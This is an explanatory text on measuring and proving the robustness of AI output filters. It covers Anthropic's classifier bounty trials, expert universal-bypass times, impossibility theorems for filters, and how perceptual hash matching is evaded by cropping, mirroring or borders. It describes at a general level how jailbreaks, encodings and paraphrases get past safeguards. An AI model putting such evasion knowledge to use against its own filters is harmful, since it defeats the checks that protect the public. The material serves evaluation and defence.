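In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a gate on chemical-weapons questions, using thousands of generated attacks whose techniques they had kept out of its training data. The gate cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. The team took this as a sign that the gate also protected against universal bypasses, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject.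 Anthropic then invited the public to attack a gate of this kind for a week, and one team found a universal bypass.

A static test can still be designed so that a classifier is less likely to pass just because it trained on similar attacks. For a later static test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, all from people whose attempts were not in the training data. Splitting the data by exchange instead of by person could have put near-identical attempts by one attacker in both the training and test sets.

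Test results also depend on how skilled the search is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a random search through combinations of known techniques with a search guided by experts. On the two models where either search worked, the guided one found roughly ten times as many universal bypasses. Running only the random search would have made those models look much safer.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

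A disguised question may get past a gate but produce an answer too vague or inaccurate to be harmful, so Sharma and colleagues graded each answer against those of a model without safeguards. They had that model answer the forbidden questions, listed the key facts in its answers, and used another language model to count how many of those facts appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. An attack succeeded on a question if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. For example, if the unguarded model averaged ten of the listed facts, an attacker needed at least five.

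The same comparison shows how much of the protection comes from the gate. When the team replayed a sample of prompts from their human trial, even the model without safeguards answered successfully only about 16% of the time, probably because attackers had changed the questions so much to avoid detection. The model's ordinary safety training lowered this to about 14%, and the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Counting every blocked prompt as a success for the gate would have included many attacks that would have failed anyway.

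Disguising a request can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Because the two results differ so much, they worry that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

Automatic grading also makes errors. In the human trial, some very long answers received among the highest scores because they mentioned many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. During the public demo, the grader sometimes refused to grade a submission, and Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had been rerun.

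Reports also set different standards for success. To count as successful, the generated attacks had to cover only a quarter of the unguarded model's topics, plus at least two harmful ones, rather than reach half its score. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls a bypass universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Anthropic's trials required answers to every question, so the two counts of universal bypasses are not comparable.

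### The 2025 trials

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to the main human trial. Of these, 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. The team estimated from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and reports this as "over 3,000". Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that answered all of them. They knew the gate's general design. For most of the trial, they could also submit a second attempt after learning which of their answers had met the half-score standard, which a real attacker would find hard to judge.

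None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant's combined reports answered more than six. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

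None of the 183 people found a universal bypass. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% among similar people, and with up to about one universal bypass per 1,600 hours of effort.

One report did appear to succeed, because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, but it would be a failure of the service, because a user would still have received the text.

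The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A gate that blocked everything would pass any test of this kind, so the result is little evidence of how well a gate with a tolerable refusal rate would perform. Sharma and colleagues then revised the classifiers. With the same policy, the new version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. It let through fewer of the replayed attacks than the prototype did, but the attackers had written them to defeat the prototype.

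The best-known figures come from a narrower gate, which covered only chemical weapons. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Anthropic had set the gate's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within three limits on false positives, two on ordinary conversations and one on OR-Bench.

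The public demo in February 2025 tested a chemical-weapons gate with eight questions. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. As in the main trial, participants received more feedback than a real attacker would. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the gate.

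Anthropic counts 339 participants and about 3,700 hours in the demo, but these figures include only people who got past the first question. A total of 13,960 people tried it and spent more than 10,000 hours. The success rate for a universal bypass is one in 339 or one in 13,960, depending on who counts as an attacker. Participants found one universal bypass in the demo's 3,700 hours and none in the prototype's 4,720 hours, but that difference could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that the demo's gate was weaker.

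### Four systems compared in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the gate in January 2026. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers meeting the half-score standard on at least six of eight questions, and divided that count by the number of attempts.

| System | Protected model | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
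|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The paper gives the rates but not the intervals. The intervals use a Poisson model for each count, the usual choice for rare independent events. For a count of 13, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2 expected events, and dividing both ends by 695 gives the rates per thousand attempts.

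Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system is the most robust of the four. Its measured rate is less than a third of the first system's, but the two intervals overlap over most of their range. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct test is better. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If their true rates were equal, the last system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, because it faced fewer attempts. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier, whose reported rate is less than half of the first system's.

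The evidence is better that the three newer systems as a group improved on the first. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 4.5% of the time. To show the same for the last system alone, Anthropic would need a longer trial. Four vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, close to the rate observed so far, would reduce the corresponding probability from 15% to about 2.5%.

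All these calculations are somewhat optimistic because they treat attempts as independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and these provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. The count of attempts also depends partly on the gate, because the team counted only users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes.

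The conditions also changed between trials. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria. Having this material should have made attacks easier to develop. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting those that answered only six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues argue that differences between the protected models matter little, at least between the first two systems, because earlier work had found the classifier to be the main source of robustness. Still, a newer model that refuses more requests by itself would make its gate look better in a trial of the whole system.

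They also report that the last system had the longest minimum time to find a vulnerability, 30 hours. This comparison favours a system with only one vulnerability, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery. If discovery times for both systems followed the same exponential distribution, the quickest of 13 would take a thirteenth as long on average.

Universal bypasses were rarer still. Participants found four for the first system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one for the second, after 100 hours. They found none for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours. For the third system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack answered all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme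 found universal bypasses for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that ends without a universal bypass therefore doesn't show that none exists. The last system also had fewer attempts than any of the others.

### Refusals and compute

To keep the comparison fair, Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems, and the cascade's second stage when used alone, to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, as in their probe tests. On live traffic, the refusal rates were lower and differed between systems. The table shows these rates and the cost of running each gate relative to the first.

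| System | Refusals on live traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newer gates refused less often than the first, so extra refusals can't explain their lower vulnerability rates. But the last gate refused about 40% more often than the third, which may explain some of its apparent advantage over that gate.

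Anthropic's announcement describes the last gate's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations when the 2025 team added a gate for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a gate with a broader policy flagged in a month of traffic to a later model. The paper's own figures show a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or a little under a third, and even these come from different models and periods.

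Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The gate can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.05% of the traffic, and the true figure is presumably lower because some flags were correct. The rate could still be higher for scientists, since 0.05% is an average over all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even though all were set to the same refusal rate on WildChat.

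The savings in compute are much better established than the gain in robustness, because an operator can measure compute on every request but has to wait for rare events to measure robustness. Anthropic estimates that the last gate would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the difference may come from the choice of model, since the same gate adds a smaller percentage when the model itself uses more compute.

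### How long experts need

Testers can also measure how long an attack takes to develop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* plots the number of harmful requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent. The curve shows whether the answers come steadily or all at once after a long search for one method, as they would with a universal bypass.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a simpler version, the time an expert needs to find a universal bypass. The institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, has found such a bypass for every system it has examined. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new method.

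Each search time is a single measurement, and search times vary a great deal. But if both systems were equally hard to break and search times followed an exponential distribution, a ratio of 40 or more in favour of the newer one would occur in only about 1 in 41 comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real. A difference between five hours and seven would be very weak evidence of improvement.

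The gains were uneven across types of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. *AI Security Leaderboard* shows a similar pattern between two versions of xAI's Grok. In biology, the guided search found ten universal bypasses for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, it found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in a public competition, the institute found that scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

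Expert hours and bounty hours are not interchangeable, because thousands of hours of bounty testing by a mixed group may produce no universal bypass for a system that a specialist could break in a day. Automation may shorten the search further. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best defended systems.

The time needed to find a bypass also applies only to the version tested. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version resisted the attack.

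## What can be proved about a filter

Even if red-teamers can't get past a filter, someone else might. A proof can rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried, but only where its assumptions hold. Some proofs put an upper bound on a filter's average error, some show that small changes to an input can't alter the verdict, and others show that no filter of a certain type can be perfect.

### Limiting the average error

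*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose a threshold so that the expected loss on the next item stays within a limit α. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so the expected loss is the miss rate.

Suppose an operator wants a miss rate of at most 10% and has 19 violating outputs that played no part in training. The three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.34. The operator picks the highest threshold at which

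(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

One miss gives 2/20, exactly 10%, and two would give 3/20. The threshold therefore goes just below 0.21, so the gate misses only the item at 0.08.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next violating output, which the procedure cautiously counts as a miss. If that output comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The gate misses it only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2/20. This probability holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one needs a low threshold and blocks many acceptable outputs.

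The general rule allows losses of different sizes:

n/(n + 1) × R(θ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

R(θ) is the average loss on the calibration items at threshold θ, and B is the largest possible loss. An operator could assign a loss of 1 to missed weapons instructions and 0.02 to missed profanity. The loss must never increase as the gate gets stricter, which excludes losses that count both misses and wrong blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their rule can fail badly for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to these losses when the chosen threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing one calibration item has little effect on the risk.

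The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 19 items, about 42% of those sets would give a true miss rate above 10%, and about 8% would give one above 20%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this average guarantee with high-probability control, which keeps the risk within the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. High-probability control requires a stricter threshold and usually more data. The Neyman-Pearson method described earlier is one example, and it needs at least 29 items for a 10% limit with 95% confidence.

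The same approach can limit false positives. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav et al., 2026) calibrated email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming to flag at most 1% of such emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the conformal threshold gave a false-positive rate of 0.8%, while a threshold tuned on an ordinary validation sample gave 4.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 4.0%, because at that rate the tuned threshold would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and the target allowed 17. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, so the tuned threshold may have flagged a large group of emails with the same score. The conformal method handles ties cautiously, but it doesn't guarantee recall, which fell from 93.8% to 87.5% with Claude and from 88.7% to 56.4% with GPT-4o.

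### When attackers change the content

These guarantees assume that the calibration items and the next item are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Attackers violate this assumption when they select requests whose outputs get past the gate.

Bista and colleagues state that if the new content differs from the calibration data by a total variation distance of ε, the limit rises from α to α + ε. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. They apply the bound to false positives, but the argument also works for misses. If 30% of violating outputs start to use a disguise that never appears in the calibration data, a 10% limit on misses rises to 40%. A gate that misses every disguised output and 10% of the others has an actual miss rate of 37%. If all violating outputs use the disguise, the limit is 110%,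 which guarantees nothing.

Conformal methods are better suited to limiting over-blocking than misses. Most people with acceptable requests aren't trying to trigger the gate, so last month's acceptable outputs are a reasonable guide to next month's, at least until the operator changes the model or attracts different users.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an adversarial version, which replaces each calibration item's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause using a defined set of changes. The operator then has to know this worst loss for every item, which is the problem certified robustness addresses.

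### Certified distances

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable margin of safety. The gate makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts, no change to the picture smaller than this radius can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

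Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "block". By the rule of three, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69. The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. For small changes, the old and new distributions of copies overlap so much that the majority label can't change until the shift reaches R, even for the worst classifier consistent with p.

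In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for changes smaller than 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test pictures, their classifier was right and provably stayed right under any such change. A standard 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. The attack on the LAION detector described earlier could move each value by up to 8 steps, which on a picture this size would make a total change of up to about 24 times the 0.5 limit.

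A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable. If the gate wrongly releases a picture, smoothing can prove that the gate will wrongly release every close variant too.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler argument for text. Some attacks add a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a forbidden request. The paper's erase-and-check procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a filter on every version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter flags that request. The certified recall is therefore the filter's recall on unaltered forbidden requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With d = 20, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts.

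That protection takes 21 checks per prompt. If the attacker can scatter extra tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows very quickly, reaching 166,751 for just three scattered tokens in a prompt of 100. The certificate applies to prompts, whereas an output gate checks text the model wrote, which may not be a known harmful text with a few tokens added.

### Why a paraphrase falls outside the radius

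*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that certificates of this sort hold only when the attack is local, such as a short string at the end. They therefore don't cover a paraphrase, which can change nearly every token and keep the meaning. Similarly, a newly generated picture isn't a slightly altered copy of a picture that the gate is known to classify correctly, so a certificate for some other picture of the same subject doesn't apply to it.

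A much larger radius would not help either. The contrast pairs in XSTest show that changing a word or two can reverse the correct verdict. A radius large enough to cover most paraphrases would therefore include many texts that need the opposite verdict, and a gate that gave the same verdict throughout the radius would misclassify them.

Certification can still make misuse harder by eliminating the easiest automated attacks, but an attacker can easily respond by asking a language model for paraphrases.

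*Beyond Red-Teaming* tries to avoid the problem by defining distance inside the classifier. Its authors took the final-layer activations of 10,000 known toxic texts and drew boxes around them. The final layer computes a weighted sum, so they could find the lowest score anywhere in a box exactly:

z_min = b + Σ min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i)

Here l_i and u_i are the box's limits for activation i, w_i is that activation's weight and b is a constant. If z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. None of the three classifiers passed this test. However, some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. Running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the misses without a proof.

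A second version fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each lay above the threshold. The results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. But GPT-2 was the weakest of the three in ordinary tests and Llama the strongest, so these percentages may depend more on how well the fitted distributions describe the activations than on how well the classifiers work. Both versions cover only the last layer and can't show that a new harmful text will produce activations inside the region.

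Distance is more meaningful for a perceptual hash, the short fingerprint that a matching filter compares with a list, because the filter is meant to find altered copies of known pictures. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train hashing networks in a way that lets the researchers prove limits on two attacks: evasion, in which an altered copy no longer matches, and collision, in which an unrelated picture does. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports average certified bounds against evasion of 0.297 and 0.128 for two versions of CertPHash. The 2026 paper's own method raised the lower bound to 0.299, but that version remained weak against collisions. A good certificate against evasion therefore doesn't rule out false matches with unrelated pictures.

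### Policies that no filter can enforce perfectly

Some policies are impossible for any classifier to enforce without error. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A gate that must block exactly the programs with some forbidden behaviour will therefore make mistakes. The usual proof of the theorem shows that a perfect checker could also determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

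Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) generalise this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect gate exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right verdict on every text. A ban on listed phrases, for example, is decidable. For an undecidable policy, every gate makes infinitely many errors, and any gate that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If a gate made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a table, and the corrected gate would decide the policy, contradicting its undecidability.

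Infinitely many errors can be a tiny share of real traffic, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. The theorem also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, because a table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, a table for 100-token answers would need 10^500 entries.

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding, that an encoded forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the gate has no information about which encodings the user knows. Any permitted text could then be the encoded form of a forbidden one, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

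The third assumption is the weakest. A soup recipe can carry a hidden message only if the user and the model share a suitable code, and a gate that receives the whole conversation may detect them setting it up. The theorem also treats every possible code alike, whereas a real gate can take into account how likely the answer to an ordinary cooking question is to be in code.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that users can combine permitted answers into something forbidden if they know how the parts fit together. A gate that judges each answer separately can't prevent this. The researchers recommend measures from computer security, including access controls and monitoring of users.

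### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that have to run in a reasonable time. Its main theorem, which is about filtering prompts, rests on two assumptions. The first is that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to open. The second is that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in. Under these assumptions, there are models for which attackers can easily write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. The proof uses a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't.

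Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs applies even to filters that use more computation than the model. For any model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This is because recognising the harm itself takes too much computation. As a more concrete example, they suggest a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

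The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than these theorems support. The theorems prove only that some models defeat every efficient filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for the prompt theorem may behave in a contrived way. The output theorem is also less worrying for instructions that a person must understand to misuse. If the user can understand them without a very long computation, computation time doesn't prevent a gate from understanding them too.

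The prompt theorem shows that a model may be able to decode a request that a filter using less compute can't. This weakness could grow if an operator upgrades the model and keeps the old filter. A probe that reads the model's activations is less exposed because it can use the results of the model's computation. The theorem covers filters without such access, so it doesn't establish whether probes work.

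### What this means for raising the cost of misuse

An imperfect gate can still make misuse difficult. Suppose it misses one harmful attempt in 1,000, attempts are independent, and the provider closes an account after ten flags. An attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one past the gate, spread over roughly 100 accounts. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such a gate for an ordinary model, but they don't give its miss rate, so the operator has to measure it. That measurement would no longer apply if someone published a reliable bypass.

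Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy specify the acceptable error rate, the conditions of use and the adversary it applies to. Where perfect enforcement is essential, they suggest controlling actions instead of text. If a system runs code written by a model, a monitor that checks each action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions, even though no gate can predict from the code alone what every program will do. This isn't possible when the output is text or an image for a person, because the gate can't stop what the person does with it.

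## How matching filters work and where they fail

The impossibility results don't apply to a matching filter that bans only exact copies of listed items, because an algorithm can always tell whether two files are identical. Altered copies are harder to filter, because the operator has to decide how much can change before a file no longer counts as a copy.

### Identical files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one bit gives a completely different string. The filter stores the hashes of the listed files and checks each new file's hash against them. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, puts the chance of a false match at about 10⁻³⁸.

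Converting a picture from JPEG to PNG also changes its hash, although the picture looks the same. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) gives figures for NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. In 2023, NCMEC received each file 2.09 times on average if only identical copies are counted, and 3.10 times if similar files are counted as the same file. Altered copies presumably account for much of the difference.

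Cryptographic hashes are even less useful for checking generated images. A model that has memorised a photograph will usually reproduce it with slightly different pixels, so the new file's hash will not be on the list.

### From a picture to 256 bits

A small change to a picture changes its perceptual hash only slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, illustrates this by dividing a picture into 25 squares and recording, with a 1 or a 0, whether each is brighter or darker than average. To compare two hashes, the filter counts the positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, 01000 and 01010 have a distance of 1. The filter reports a match if the distance is at or below a threshold.

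Most of the large internet platforms that Grimm surveyed scan uploads with perceptual hashes, typically Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Ofcom groups PhotoDNA with the methods that divide a picture into squares, but PhotoDNA measures edge strength in each square instead of brightness. Microsoft restricts access to the software, so few independent tests of it exist.

PDQ is easier to examine because Facebook published the code, as Davis and Rosen (2019) announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*. The documentation for one version, on the software site pkg.go.dev, describes how it works. The program shrinks the picture, converts it to grey and smooths it down to a grid of 64 × 64 values. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 (16 × 16)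 of the broader patterns and turns each strength into a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 otherwise.

The same documentation recommends counting two pictures as a match if their distance is 31 or less. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by Australian police and university researchers, gives the limit as 30. The two limits are nearly equivalent because distances are usually even. Half of the strengths normally lie above the median, so a hash normally has 128 ones, and two hashes with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places. Odd distances occur mainly with poor-quality pictures.

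### Why chance matches are rare but false matches are not

If all 256 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, comparing two unrelated pictures would be like tossing 256 coins. The average distance would be 128, with a standard deviation of 8, and the chance of a match would be

P(distance ≤ 31) = Σ C(256, i) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over i from 0 to 31, ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

A service that compared a billion pictures a day with a list of ten million would make 10¹⁶ comparisons a day, but its first false match would take more than 10¹⁸ years on average.

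*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. On average, the PDQ hashes of two photographs differed in exactly half of their bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, close to the figure for coin tosses. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which would almost never happen in 50 million comparisons if the bits were independent. That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

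Real pictures violate the assumption because many have similar layouts. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their broad patterns of light and dark are alike. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were more often 1 than 0, or the reverse, particularly within their collection of abuse images. The bias was weaker when they combined that collection with others.

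An average over random pairs hides this problem, since most random pairs have little in common. Suppose one pair in ten billion shows different scenes with nearly the same layout, and half of those pairs match. The false-match rate is then at least one in 20 billion comparisons, over 10²⁶ times the figure for independent bits. A realistic test therefore needs both random photographs and pictures that resemble the listed ones.

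Some hashes do badly even on random photographs. ColourHash, which has 44 bits and records the distribution of colours, gave three groups of more than 20,000 Flickr photographs identical hashes.

### What ordinary edits do to a hash

McKeown and Buchanan also edited 250,000 photographs in seven ways and compared each result with its original. The table shows the average share of hash bits that changed for PDQ and NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple built with a neural network. PDQ's threshold of 31 bits is 12.1% of its bits.

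| Change to the picture | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement by half | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping of 5% from each side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Black border | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| A different photograph | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ is robust to edits that preserve an image's layout. Mirroring changes the layout, so the hash of a mirrored photograph is about as far from the original's hash as the hash of an unrelated photograph. A filter can catch mirrored copies by also hashing the mirror image of every picture it checks, which doubles the number of comparisons.

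The police test gave similar results on 225,887 images from real investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies converted to another file format but missed just over half of those with a watermark. The watermark was an opaque logo a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side, much larger than McKeown and Buchanan's, which was usually a tenth of the picture's height. Removing less than 5% of a picture raised the distance above 30. Extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions reduced the average distance for cropped pictures to about 57, but using them would require a threshold near 60 and cause more false matches.

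Adding the same element to unrelated pictures can also make their hashes more similar. When the same black border was added to every photograph, the average distance between the hashes of different photographs fell from 50.0% to 47.9% for PDQ and from 49.2% to 32.8% for Blockhash, an older method. An image generator that adds a frame or logo to every output should therefore run the filter first.

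Facebook's companion method for video, TMK+PDQF, combines information from the frames over time. Dalins and colleagues found that it recognised videos after their format or size changed, but adding a five-second title screen greatly reduced its success.

### How false matches grow

Scheffler and Mayer cite 3 in 100 million as the lowest false-positive rate they know of for a perceptual hash. The figure comes from Apple (2021), a security review of the company's planned scanning system for its iCloud photo service. Apple reported checking 100 million photographs against a list of hashes from NCMEC and finding three false matches. This rate is per photograph checked against the whole list, so the rate per comparison would be far lower.

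With only three false matches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 in 100 million. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 6 in a million, 200 times the headline figure. Lawful pornography may resemble the listed images more than holiday photographs do, and this test is too small to show that its false-match rate is equally low.

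If V is the number of pictures checked per day, N the number of listed items and q the average chance of a false match per comparison, then

expected false matches per day ≈ V × N × q

In Apple's test, N × q was 3 in 100 million. The table applies that rate to different traffic volumes, then shows the effect of a list ten times as long with similar entries.

| Pictures per day | List like Apple's | List ten times as long |
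|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 3 | 30 |
| 4.5 billion | 135 | 1,350 |

Scheffler and Mayer calculated the 135 from a 2017 estimate of how many pictures people shared each day on WhatsApp. In practice, the number depends on which entries the operator adds. A nearly blank picture can produce many false matches, and PDQ gives each picture a quality score so that operators can leave such entries out.

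Precision will also be low if a generator rarely reproduces listed pictures. If one output in a billion did so and the filter caught every copy, a false-match rate of 3 in 100 million would mean about 30 false matches for each correct one.

Apple planned to act on an account only after it had about 30 matches and a person had reviewed them. It assumed a cautious false-match rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of five million photographs would have five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion if the errors were independent. They would not be independent across forty near-identical shots of one scene. An output gate can use such a threshold to decide whether to close an account, but it has to decide whether to release each picture based on that picture alone.

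### Matching text and code

For text, a filter can look up n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" has 12 words and therefore eight five-word runs. The first two are "it was the best of" and "was the best of times". The operator stores every run from the protected texts, and the filter looks for the same runs in each output. A small n catches short quotations but also flags common phrases. Raising n reduces these false matches but makes the filter miss more of the short quotations.

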